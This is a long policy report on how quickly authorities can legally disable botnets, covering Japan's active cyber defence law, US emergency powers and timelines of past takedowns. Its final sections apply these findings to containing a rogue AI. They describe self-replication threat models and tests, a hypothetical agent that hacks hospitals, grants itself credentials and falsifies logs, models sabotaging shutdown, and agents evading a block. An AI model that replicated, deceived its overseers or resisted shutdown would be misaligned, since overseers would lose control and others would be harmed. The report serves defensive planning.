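Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations or put them under government control if he proclaims a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. He can close facilities for wire communication only if he proclaims a state or threat of war. That power lasts until six months after the war or threat ends, unless the president or Congress ends it sooner. The government must compensate the owners of facilities it takes over.

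President Roosevelt used the radio power in December 1941, after the attack on Pearl Harbor. No president is known to have used Section 706 to shut down part of the internet. In 2010, senators who proposed new emergency powers over critical networks argued that their bill would be narrower than Section 706.

The power would work poorly against a botnet. Closing a network would disconnect hospitals and businesses along with the infected computers, which would still have the malware when service returned. The power also doesn't extend to foreign networks. It is unclear whether a data centre counts as a facility for wire communication, and a court might have to decide that during the emergency.

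### Japan's active cyber defence law

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed two laws on what the government calls active cyber defence. One covers information about attacks, and the other amends older laws so that police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, can access and disable machines used in an attack.

The Cabinet Secretariat's bill *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律* sets out the details in a new article of the police law. The head of the National Police Agency designates officers with the necessary skills. These officers may act if they find communications or files that someone is using, or appears to be using, in a cyberattack, and if they must act urgently because leaving them alone could cause serious harm to life, health or property. They can order the machine's administrator to delete the files or delete the files themselves over the network.

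The National Cybersecurity Office's *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025) describes how this would work. Officers log in remotely, for instance through a software flaw, and look for malicious programs. They then stop or delete them, or change the settings to keep the attacker out. The FBI's router cleanups worked in much the same way, but Japanese police don't need a judge's warrant. In *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* (2026), the blogger Jxck compares this power to police powers to take a knife from an attacker or enter a house where someone is screaming.

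Officers need approval from an independent commission instead. The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats* identifies it as the Japan Active Cyber Defence Oversight Commission, headed by Hiroko Kondo, a former chief of the Sapporo High Court. The prime minister appoints her and four other members with the consent of both houses of the Diet.

The officers may act without approval if there is no time to get it. The bill's example is an attack already under way that could seriously disrupt an important computer, such as one that runs infrastructure. The officers must then notify the commission "promptly", but the law sets no deadline in hours. The commission checks whether they acted properly and can recommend that the police make changes.

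A second requirement may take longer. Unless officers have good reason to believe a machine is in Japan, only National Police Agency officers may act, and they must first consult the foreign minister. The emergency exception covers the commission's approval but not this consultation. According to the National Cybersecurity Office, 99.4% of the attack traffic police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses, so most operations will probably require the consultation. The law sets no deadline for the minister either. Police could save time by agreeing in advance whom to call and what information the ministry needs.

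The foreign minister checks that the operation is legal under international law. If entering a foreign server violates another country's sovereignty, Japan may rely on the doctrine of necessity. The doctrine requires that the action be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and that it not seriously harm an essential interest of the other country. It could be hard to show that the action is the only way if the server is in, say, the Netherlands, where the police or the hosting company might disconnect it within hours.

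The military has a narrower role. The prime minister can order it to act against a highly organized attack from abroad on certain important computers. The risk of serious disruption must be high, the military's special technology or information must be indispensable, and the commission that oversees the police must request or agree to the operation. The order must specify the targets, the measures and how long they may last. Military units then work with the police and need the same approvals.

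### When the powers took effect

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | The government announces its plan for active cyber defence |
| 16 May 2025 | The Diet passes the laws |
| 1 April 2026 | Planned start of the oversight commission |
| 1 October 2026 | Police and military powers to disable servers take effect |
| 23 November 2027 | Powers to collect communications data take effect |

Japan Today's *Japan to enforce cyber measures to neutralize hostile servers* gives the commission's date, and Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) gives the last date. Japan took more than three and a half years to create the power to disable servers, slightly longer than the United States took to amend Rule 41.

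Japanese police can disable a hostile server almost 14 months before they can use the new data powers to find one, which is an unusual order. Until then, they have to rely on reports from companies and other governments, and on ordinary investigations.

### GMO's request

The first public test came within weeks, when the hosting company GMO Internet announced on 24 October 2026 that it had asked the government to use active cyber defence. GMO had discovered on 20 October that someone had broken into its systems, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *日本互联网集团GMO被黑客攻击 求政府“主动”出击打黑*. The attack may have affected 26,739 servers, which the company rented to customers for automated currency trading. Jiji Press's *ＧＭＯ、能動的防御を要請＝不正アクセス攻撃で政府に* reports that customers lost money through unauthorized trades and that the apparent attackers demanded payment.

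Mynavi News' *能動的サイバー防御とは* (2026) explains that such a request doesn't oblige the government to act. Officials must still decide whether the case meets the legal test. The head of GMO's parent group acknowledged that GMO isn't one of the infrastructure operators designated by the government, but asked officials to consider the effect on people's savings and daily lives instead.

He had a point, because the police power covers serious harm to property, not only attacks on designated operators. But police must also know which machines to enter. GMO stopped or isolated the affected servers itself, so the new power would have helped only against machines the attackers controlled elsewhere.

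It isn't publicly known whether police used the power. Jxck notes that the authorities don't announce such operations, so even a successful first use might remain secret.

### The American programme for company hackers

Japan's law gives private companies no right to break into an attacker's systems, unlike the programme that the White House ordered in August 2026.

| | Japan's law | US programme |
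|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Designated police officers; the military in special cases | Vetted companies |
| Who approves | An independent commission | A director from the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security |
| When | Before the action, or notice afterwards if there is no time | In writing, before the action |
| Target | A machine used in an attack, whoever is behind it | Foreign criminal groups |

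NSPM-13 saves time by delegating decisions, whereas Japan keeps an outside reviewer but lets officers postpone the review. Japanese police also don't have to establish who is behind an attack, but they must know enough about the machine to show that it is dangerous.

### Safeguards and objections

Critics worry that officials will call too many situations emergencies and that a later review can't undo the damage. In *能動的サイバー防御法案は、インターネット常時監視法案・サイバー版先制攻撃法案だ!*, the lawyer Yuichi Kaido (海渡, 2025) called disabling foreign servers an unconstitutional first strike. He also questioned whether Japanese police could be trusted to obey the law, citing their investigation of the machinery maker Ohkawara Kakohki. Police had arrested its executives over alleged illegal exports, but prosecutors later dropped the charges. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More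 Offensive Posture* raises similar questions about oversight and how other countries might react.

In public, the government has mainly addressed privacy concerns. In March 2026 its chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, said that officials would analyse only "mechanical data", such as IP addresses, under independent supervision (Jiji Press, *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct*). Software must select the relevant data and delete the rest before anyone reads it, and officials who misuse the data can go to prison for up to four years. Officials may not collect communications within Japan without consent, though Jxck quotes a minister as saying that some members of the ruling parties want to allow this.

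These rules limit what officials can learn but wouldn't prevent them from disabling the wrong server, a risk that other safeguards address. Officers must not interfere unduly with legitimate business. They must tell a machine's administrator without delay what they did, unless this would make it harder to prevent harm or they can't find the administrator. The commission must report to the Diet how many approvals police and the military requested, how many it granted and how often they acted without approval. If most operations bypass prior approval, the Diet should be able to see that from the figures, even when the operations remain secret.

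The other laws differ in how soon someone outside the investigation checks an urgent action.

| Procedure | What it allows | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone warrant | The same as an ordinary warrant | A judge, before the action |
| Exigent circumstances | Search or seizure | A judge, if someone challenges it later |
| Section 2702 | Disclosure of data | The provider, before it discloses anything |
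| Section 3125 | Tracing | A judge, within 48 hours |
| Emergency e-Evidence order for message contents | Disclosure of data | A judge beforehand; the provider's country within 96 hours |
| Section 706 | Closing or controlling networks | No prior court approval |
| Japan's police power | Entering and disabling machines | The commission, before the action or promptly afterwards |

Japan's emergency exception would be easier to defend with a fixed deadline for review. The 48-hour limit on American tracing shows that a law can allow immediate action and still require quick review. German law has a similar rule for a more intrusive power. In urgent cases, the head of the Federal Criminal Police Office can order a secret search of a computer to prevent terrorism, but the order lapses unless a court confirms it within three days. A review deadline wouldn't restore a wrongly disabled server, but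 it would barely delay the police.

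## What took the time across the cases

Emergency procedures save only the time that approval would otherwise take, and the table below shows how long approval took in each takedown. An empty cell means no public document gives the dates. Where the authorities published only the date of their announcement, the execution time is measured to that date and is an upper limit.

| Case | Preparation | Decision | Execution | Length of effect |
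|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac, 2010 | | Less than 1 day | Up to 2 days | At least 6 months |
| Rustock, 2011 | | 28 days | Up to 8 days | |
| Coreflood, 2011 | | 1 day | Up to 1 day | |
| Kelihos, 2011 | | | | Under 5 months |
| VPNFilter, 2018 | At least 274 days | Less than 1 day | 1 day | |
| Necurs, 2020 | About 8 years | | Up to 5 days | |
| TrickBot (Microsoft), 2020 | | About 1 week, with execution | | Up to 16 days |
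| Emotet, 2021 | Over 3 years, to the action | | | About 10 months |
| Exchange, 2021 | 29–38 days | Up to 9 days | About 4 days | |
| Cyclops Blink, 2022 | At least 23 days, with decision | | Up to 19 days | |
| KV botnet, 2023 | At least 196 days | Less than 1 day | About 2 days | |
| Qakbot, 2023 | At least 466 days | Less than 1 day | 4 days | 95–108 days |
| PlugX, 2024 | About 11 months, with decision | | 128 days | |
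| Endgame, first phase, 2024 | 757 days in France, to the action | | | Up to 12 months (Bumblebee) |
| Lumma Stealer, 2025 | | Up to 8 days, with execution | | |
| Amadey and StealC, 2026 | | 1 day | Up to 8 days | Under 5 months (StealC) |

Conficker, Avalanche and Cyber Command's operation against TrickBot are missing because their dates are too vague.

The preparation column is the least reliable because each count starts from a different kind of event. Qakbot's 466 days start with an undercover operation, the KV botnet's 196 days with a public warning, and Emotet's three years with a school district's call to the FBI. A difference of a few months between two rows therefore means little.

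### Whether courts are the slow step

Eight cases have a separate figure for the court's decision, and in six of them the court took a day or less. The Exchange decision took at most nine days, and the public dates don't allow a closer estimate. Only the Rustock decision clearly took longer than a day, because the judge first asked for an answer to a new legal question. Four cases have figures for preparation, decision and execution. Preparation took about 99% of the total for VPNFilter, the KV botnet and Qakbot, and between 69% and 90% for the Exchange servers.

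The warrant cases may make judges look a little faster than they were. An agent normally swears to the affidavit before the judge, so the oath and the judge's signature tend to fall on the same day, even if the judge has been reading a draft for a week. Civil suits are better evidence of how long judges took, because the complaint has its own filing date. In the Waledac, Coreflood, and Amadey and StealC suits, judges still issued the orders on the day the complaint was filed or the next day.

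Approval inside the government is harder to date. The Justice Department also approved the Exchange operation, according to the FBI's notice, which doesn't include the date. Permission for Glowing Symphony, the military operation against Islamic State, took several weeks, about as long as Microsoft waited for the slowest court.

In *Beheading Hydras*, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) propose replacing court cases with a procedure like the one ICANN requires for trademark disputes, in which independent arbitrators decide who keeps a domain. They expect it to be cheaper and probably faster. Arbitration might save a plaintiff from dealing with many registrars separately, but a court decision usually takes only a day, so there is little time to save there. They also found that some domains in the 2012 Zeus case led to Microsoft's sinkhole before the takedown date in the court papers,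 so defenders don't always wait for the order.

### How much of the preparation is legal work

The law can still cause long delays before anyone applies to a court. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), a study of police action against websites that sell cyberattacks, describes takedowns as a long process of gathering evidence, following legal procedures and doing paperwork. It also says the speed depends heavily on the incentives of whoever requests the takedown.

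No agency has published a breakdown of its preparation time, but warrant renewals give a rough idea of how long the legal work takes once the technical work is done. The FBI renewed its PlugX warrant about every two weeks, so each renewal application took no longer than that. A first application takes longer because the agent has to write the whole explanation and lawyers have to check it. Even two months would be a small part of Qakbot's 466 days.

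The StealC case supports the same conclusion. Police prepared their second action against StealC much faster than they prepared Endgame's first phase, with no known change in the law, although the second action was also smaller.

Some tasks would be necessary even if no judge had to approve the operation. A careful agency would still test a deletion command before sending it to strangers' computers, as the FBI did in the Exchange case. Police also need proof that a server belongs to a botnet, both to satisfy the court and to avoid shutting down the wrong server. A lower legal standard would save time on these tasks only if agencies were willing to make more mistakes.

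The clearest legal delays occur when cases cross borders. Police had no lawful way into Emotet's main servers for about five months, and the action against SocksEscort came about 21 months after the tip. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network points out that no central body can confirm that a botnet exists, so police must show the threat again to registries in other countries.

Borders can't explain all of the delay. In the KV case, the FBI acted only on routers in the United States and still took at least 196 days to apply for a warrant.

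### The causes of delay

Delays came from the target, the authorities' choices and the law. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether a faster decision by a court or official would have helped.

| Delay | Source | Example | Would faster approval help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding every domain and back-up channel | Target | Conficker's 50,000 names a day | No |
| Servers beyond the reach of police | Target | Emotet's servers in Russia | Only if the foreign state agreed |
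| Secrecy | Authorities | Microsoft's sealed lawsuits | Slightly |
| Identifying and arresting suspects | Authorities | The first phase of Endgame | No |
| Acting everywhere on one day | Authorities | Emotet | Only in the slowest country |
| Evidence for the application | Law | The KV botnet | No, but a lower standard of proof might |
| Orders from several countries | Law | Emotet | Yes |
| No suitable legal power | Law | The 2016 amendment to Rule 41 | No, because a legislature or rules committee must act first |

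Operators can also undo defenders' finished work. Nadji and colleagues recount that defenders took over the domains of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, but its operators bribed a registrar to give the domains back.

The authorities often have good reasons for choosing to delay. In 2011 American authorities acted against DNSChanger, which sent its victims to false websites. ITPro's *The war on botnets* argues that a warning to the operators could have ruined five years of work. Rove Digital, the Estonian company behind the botnet, had moved its servers before when it sensed police getting close. But secrecy also slows the work, because police can't ask every registry and foreign prosecutor to prepare at once.

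Many delays have more than one source. Emotet's operators put servers in several countries, which slowed police down because their legal powers end at the border. Police also decided to act everywhere on the same day, so they had to wait for the slowest country. They could have avoided that wait by accepting a less complete takedown.

### What the public record leaves out

Almost all of these cases ended in an announced success. If a judge refuses a warrant, or a foreign ministry takes so long that the botnet moves, the agency has little reason to publicize it. The typical decision time of a day or less therefore comes from successful applications, and the average for all applications could be longer. Prosecutors may also drop weak applications before they reach a judge, and the time spent on those would count as preparation if anyone recorded it.

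The study of attack-for-hire websites is a rare source of information on targets that police left alone, because the researchers tracked the whole market. Police left out one site because it failed a test attack, and another because its domain and hosting were both outside the United States. Two large services that claimed more than half of all attacks stayed online through both rounds of seizures.

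Most of the long preparation times were reported by the organizations involved. Britain's "nearly two years" for Emotet and Microsoft's "eight years" for Necurs come from announcements of success, where a long effort sounds impressive. The figures may be accurate, but they don't separate active work from months when the case waited behind others. Official sources also give three different starting dates for Endgame.

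The results of takedowns are also hard to evaluate. Manos Antonakakis, who co-wrote *Beheading Hydras*, led a USENIX conference session called *Revisiting Takedowns*. According to the session description, outsiders can objectively evaluate only a handful of takedowns, and the press has praised short-term gains while security staff dealt with the failures.

### Studies that measured the results

Nadji and colleagues checked whether three of Microsoft's takedowns had missed any domains. They used a large North American internet provider's records of which domains had pointed to which addresses. For each takedown, they looked for other domains that had led to the same servers in the week before. They then calculated a ratio:

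ratio = median daily lookups of the suspicious domains ÷ median daily lookups of the domains in the takedown

A ratio above 1 suggests that defenders missed domains that infected machines were using. Among domains that known malware had contacted, the ratio was 0.91 for Kelihos, 0.98 for Zeus and 13.8 for 3322.org, the domain Microsoft took over to stop Nitol. Microsoft's count of the hundreds of millions of connections it blocked on 3322.org left out malicious domains elsewhere that used the same servers.

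The ratio is only a rough guide, because lookups only approximate the number of infected machines and nobody has a full list of a botnet's domains. When the researchers counted every domain with a poor reputation, the ratio was well above 1 in all three cases, though some of those domains may have belonged to other criminals.

They also examined 45 botnets that were active in April 2013 and concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them through domain names alone, because the malware had neither a domain generation algorithm nor a peer-to-peer backup. For most botnets of that time, then, defenders mainly needed a complete list of domains. They designed their software to produce such lists faster, which would shorten preparation without any change in the law.

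Other studies measured crime before and after takedowns. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) summarizes a 2015 study by Edwards and colleagues that modelled how much spam came from individual internet providers. The 2015 study found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, but those that included a seizure seemed to work best over the long term. Ife and colleagues used download records from 12 million Symantec customers to follow three malware operations for a year after police and companies acted against them in late 2015. The operations moved their activity elsewhere or continued in defiance of the authorities.

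Vu and colleagues had the most detailed data. They studied "booters", websites where customers pay a few dollars a month to flood a target with traffic. Police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters on 14 December 2022, and 13 more domains on 5 May 2023. Some of the researchers helped police monitor and rank the booters beforehand. The team also ran the warning page that replaced the seized sites, which let it count visitors to them. It then compared the number of attacks in four sets of records with the number expected from earlier trends and the time of year.

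| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time until they returned | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks | A fall for up to about six weeks | No significant effect |

In records from one network of decoy servers, weekly attacks fell from about 45,000 to 25,000 after the December seizures. Attacks were about 39% below the expected level (95% confidence interval 3% to 62%), based on a model coefficient of −0.499. The seizures may have achieved less than this estimate suggests, because attacks also tend to fall around Christmas. Two of the four sets of records showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown.

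Operators seem to have learned from the first round of seizures. After the second round, the median time from registering a new domain to getting the site back online was one hour for the nine booters that police had seized twice, compared with eight hours for all the booters that returned after the first round. The share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88% to 69%. If that continues, police will need more foreign orders in later rounds. The numbers are too small for a reliable statistical test.

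Some operators prepare for a seizure before it happens. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes a booter that lost its domain in an earlier round of seizures, in December 2018. Someone had registered a replacement domain that June and left it unused. Within three days of the seizure, the replacement was among the world's million most visited websites.

A booter can return faster than a botnet because it needs only a new web address and a message to its customers, while a botnet's operator has to reach or replace the infected machines. Both may return at a smaller scale. The booters' new domains received 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, and Qakbot's first campaign after its takedown was small.

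### Whether longer preparation gave a longer effect

Only Emotet, Qakbot and the first phase of Endgame have figures for both preparation time and length of effect. Whether longer preparation goes with a longer effect in these cases depends on when Qakbot's preparation is taken to have begun. Qakbot had the shortest preparation and the shortest effect, but the FBI had been investigating it since 2011, and counted from then its preparation would be the longest of the three. Results also varied within Endgame's first phase, even though police had prepared to attack the targets together. Bumblebee was back within a year, while Pikabot and IcedID have not been targeted again.

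The booter seizures don't show a benefit either. In December 2018 police seized 15 booter domains, and attacks recovered in about six weeks. The campaign that began in 2022 seized four times as many domains and added fake booters and online warnings, but attacks recovered just as quickly. Vu and colleagues note that LockBit, a ransomware group, resurfaced one week after a coordinated international operation.

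Longer preparation may still help. Police probably spend the most time on the botnets that are hardest to remove, so a simple comparison of long and short preparations would hide some of the benefit. But the work done during preparation probably matters more than its length. Nadji and colleagues judged the 2011 takedown of Kelihos largely a success because the domains stopped working, but the malware had a peer-to-peer backup that may have helped it return. More time would have helped only if Microsoft had used it to deal with that backup.

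Investigators may still need warrants against a botnet after its operator is arrested. Police in Spain arrested Peter Levashov, whom American investigators identified as the operator of the Kelihos botnet, on 7 April 2017. In an application stamped 23 August, the FBI sought permission to send infected computers new lists of machines to contact (US Department of Justice, 2017). A warrant stamped 29 November, reproduced with *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41* (Peterson, 2017), allowed agents to block the computers' communication with the botnet's control network. Another application, in *United States v Levashov* (US Department of Justice, 2018), is stamped 30 May 2018, almost 14 months after the arrest.

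## What the record predicts for action against a rogue AI

In the incidents of 2026, the companies could switch their own agents off. Botnet takedowns are the closest precedent for an AI system that nobody can simply switch off, and they suggest an argument that permission would come too late:

1. A rogue AI would run on other people's machines in several countries.
2. Anyone who wanted to stop it there would need the same consents as for a botnet takedown.
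3. Takedowns have taken weeks to years from first awareness to action.
4. The AI would spread or move within that time.

If all four statements are true, defenders will get permission to act against a list of machines that is already out of date.

### Where the copies would run

The idea that a rogue AI would spread across other people's machines comes partly from METR's rogue replication threat model (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024). Vermeer's 2025 RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, cites the model for a scenario in which an AI copies itself around the world over the internet and coordinates the copies.

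Researchers have started to test whether AI agents copy themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent putting a complete, working copy of itself, including the model, on other machines without human supervision. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes a test in which the agent runs on linked servers set up like a company's and gets an ordinary job, such as keeping a service running under a changing load. The testers record whether the agent decides to copy itself, whether the copy works, and whether the agent checks that the copy solved the problem. The 2026 report adds a harsher test, in which an automatic process regularly scales back the services to free up resources.

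In the 2025 test, the agent has access to the servers from the start. The test can show whether an agent copies itself when it has the means, but not whether it could break into someone else's server or rent its own, and stay hidden there.

Hardware also limits where copies can go. Botnet malware can run on a home router, whereas a large AI model needs expensive processors that are mostly in data centres, so defenders would have fewer places to search. But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) points out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a rogue AI are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it. A smaller model could run in still more places, though it would probably be less capable.

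An agent may also use a model on the developer's servers instead of its own copy. Its own program can then run on almost any device, but the developer can stop it by closing its account. An agent with its own copy doesn't depend on the developer but needs suitable hardware. It could keep the model on a few powerful servers and hide them behind thousands of hacked routers. Defenders would then face much the same task as with Emotet, which hid its control servers behind other machines.

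### Providers that can act without a court

A hosting company generally doesn't need a court order to end its service to a customer who breaks its terms, and the Dutch provider cut off Asocks without one. If a rogue AI runs on rented servers at a cooperative company, stopping it there may take only hours once someone has identified the servers. Acting against a rogue AI therefore requires the same consents as a botnet takedown mainly when the machines' owners refuse, can't be reached or don't know they have a problem.

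Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps, from the most precise to the most disruptive.

| Step | Who acts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the activity | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides it, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
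| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force others to disconnect it from the internet | Network companies and the data centre's landlord | Someone misses a connection, or the legal powers don't fit |
| Cut the electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses machines abroad |

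The first four steps depend mainly on companies that can act on their own authority. If a data centre operator were unwilling, a court order could compel it to act, but getting one would take time.

Colgan and colleagues also give an example in which those companies fail to act. A medium-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals, and demands payments it calls consulting fees. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account and gives the firm false logs. The developer has no control over the adapted agent, the host has a paying customer, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. A court could order the operator to shut down the hardware, which is all in one place, but nobody knows that an order is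 needed.

Stolen accounts cause a similar problem. A provider that closes one account may leave others running, and each closure may cut off a real customer. Some hosts also won't cooperate, as LastLine found when it tried to disconnect Pushdo. If a rogue AI rented from such a host, the courts would have to be involved again.

A provider can also identify the wrong customer, because a rogue AI's use of processors may look much like any other customer's AI work. The No-IP case shows how many innocent users one mistaken disconnection can affect. A quick suspension is easier to justify than a quick deletion, because the provider keeps the machine's contents and can limit the harm of a mistake by restarting it.

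### A crime without a human author

If owners and hosts don't act, US investigators would probably seek a remote-access warrant like the one they used for the Exchange servers. But the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains that investigators can get this kind of warrant only when investigating violations of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5). That section applies to people who, for example, knowingly send malicious code and intentionally cause damage, or intentionally access a computer without permission and recklessly damage it. If an AI copies itself onto a hospital's servers and no human intended it to, it is unclear whether anyone has violated the section.

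After the Hugging Face attack, lawyers started writing about how the law applies when an AI system causes an intrusion. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that Congress wrote the law's tests of intent for human beings, and that no court has decided how to apply them in such a case. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) similarly writes that a person who knowingly carried out the same intrusion would be committing a crime, but that the question is harder when an agent does it.

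One solution is to look for a person or company earlier in the chain of events. Cohen and colleagues argue that a developer may be reckless if it turns off a capable model's safeguards and tests it while it is connected to outside networks. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further instructions from him. They also cite a 2021 case in which a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car.

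These cases are of limited help when a developer's model escapes against instructions. Morris released his program on purpose, and Porsche meant to send its update. A developer whose model escapes hasn't clearly intended to access anyone's computer, and the recklessness provision of § 1030(a)(5) requires intentional access even if the damage is only reckless.

Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a criminal case would succeed, because the company would have to have been at least reckless. He adds that it should be easier to prove that a developer could have foreseen such an incident now that incidents have begun to happen. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), lawsuits against AI companies would most likely be for negligence. Such a lawsuit may get victims compensation, but it doesn't establish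 the crime that a warrant requires.

However, investigators need much less evidence for a warrant than for a conviction. Probable cause requires only a fair probability, which can be less than 50%. In the first days of an intrusion, investigators would rarely know whether a person was directing it, and a human hacker would usually be the more likely explanation. A judge could reasonably sign a warrant on that basis.

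The difficulty would increase as investigators learned more. A long cleanup needs repeated warrants, as the PlugX cleanup did. By the second or third application against a rogue AI, investigators might have to tell the judge that nobody seemed to be in control of it. The government could still argue that the developer had been reckless, or that someone had stolen the model and released it. But a judge might want time to consider the question, as the Rustock judge did in 2011.

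Other American powers have the same gap. The fraud injunction that prosecutors used against Coreflood, under § 1345, applies "if a person is" committing or about to commit certain offences. A bill in the 2021–22 Congress would have extended it to botnets, but the gap would have remained because, by the Congressional Research Service's description, the test still depended on a violation of § 1030(a)(5). Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers, which also implies a user.

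TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* argues that British computer misuse law still applies when software carries out the intrusion, but that intent becomes harder to establish. Japan's new police power seems to fit a rogue AI better, because officers can disable a machine without identifying who is behind the attack.

Owners can still clean their machines or let the FBI do it, so the legal gap matters most for the many victims who never respond.

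### How much of the delay would remain

An agency facing a fast-spreading AI would have less reason than in a botnet case to keep watching, wait for arrests or act in every country on the same day. The 274 days before the VPNFilter application and the 466 before Qakbot's are therefore poor predictions. The 38 days between Microsoft's report on the Exchange attacks and the FBI's warrant are a better guide, and in an emergency the government could apply for a warrant while still asking owners to clean their own servers.

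The technical work would be harder to shorten. Investigators would still have to find the machines and test a way to remove the AI without damaging anything else. A rogue AI might have no equivalent of Emotet's update system or PlugX's self-delete command, and it might detect the attempt.

Exercises run by RAND suggest that having no human operator to identify would not save investigators time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

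Before they knew this, the players disagreed widely about what to do. They thought the United States should prepare for conflict around Taiwan if China was responsible, but work with China at once to lock down networks if a rogue AI was, and it could hardly do both. They found some measures worth taking in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The week's wait was part of the script, so it doesn't show how long identification would take. In the Hugging Face case, identification took nine days from the start of the break-in.

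Prosecutors could also draft the legal parts of orders in advance and agree on the wording of foreign requests with the officials who would receive them, as the Frankfurt prosecutors did for Emotet. But until the AI appears, nobody can list the machines, gather the evidence, test the removal command or know which countries it will be in. Advance drafting might save days in the United States and perhaps weeks abroad, where the paperwork takes longest.

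### What a delay would cost

Suppose the number of copies of a rogue AI doubles every seven days. After *t* days, it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/7). The table applies this formula to delays from earlier cases, starting with 100 copies.

| Delay | Example | Growth | Copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Court's decision on Coreflood | 1.1-fold | 110 |
| 28 days | Court's decision on Rustock | 16-fold | 1,600 |
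| 38 days | Exchange, from Microsoft's report to the warrant | 43-fold | 4,300 |
| 274 days | Preparation for VPNFilter | About 600 billion-fold | Impossible |

The last result is impossible because there aren't nearly enough computers. The supply of hardware would limit the number of copies long before then. If the AI could reach enough suitable hardware for 5,000 copies, for example, it would use all of it in about 40 days. A longer delay would add no copies, but it would give the existing ones more time to do harm.

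This example is not a forecast. The seven days are an assumption, and the formula holds only if every copy finds new hardware equally easily and nobody removes any copies. Copying a large model also means moving a very large file, which a host might notice.

Under the same assumptions, if defenders removed 94% of a rogue AI's copies, the share of TrickBot's known servers that Microsoft removed, and then stopped, the remaining 6% would grow back to the original number in about four weeks. To hold the total steady at 4,300, defenders would have to remove about 450 copies a day, while the PlugX operation cleaned about 33 computers and networks a day. An order that also covers copies found later would therefore help more than getting a ruling in an hour instead of a day.

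The argument assumes that an AI would adapt, which is less certain. Human operators do, as TrickBot's did. OpenAI's agents also found a new way onto the internet after the company blocked the first, but they were running on OpenAI's machines and didn't have to find and keep their own hardware while defenders tried to take it away.

### Last resorts and emergency powers

Vermeer examines three options the United States could use on its own, quickly and worldwide, if a rogue AI threatened humanity or the survival of the government. In effect, he considers whether defenders could succeed without waiting for other countries' consent. He finds none of the options reliable.

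The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer estimates that 50 to 100 explosions would be needed to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings would still protect many of the machines inside them, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

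Another option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer thinks the domain name system might be the easiest part to target, because only 12 organizations run its root servers, the top level of the directory that turns names into numerical addresses. Nine of them are based in the United States. But stored copies of the directory would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the internet to coordinate.

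The remaining option is to release specialized AI programs that delete the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. These programs don't exist yet, and Vermeer warns that people could lose control of them too.

Vermeer suggests that defenders who know where the AI is running might do better to cut the power to a group of data centres or a region. But Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this quickly. On-site backup power also kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection. If the AI can move to other hardware faster than officials can find it and issue an order, cutting the power probably won't work.

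Most proposals made in 2026 would give governments more authority over developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require large AI companies to stay able to restrict or shut down their models. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order if, for example, a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction, or unintended behaviour caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would carry out the order itself. Ignoring an order could cost it up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

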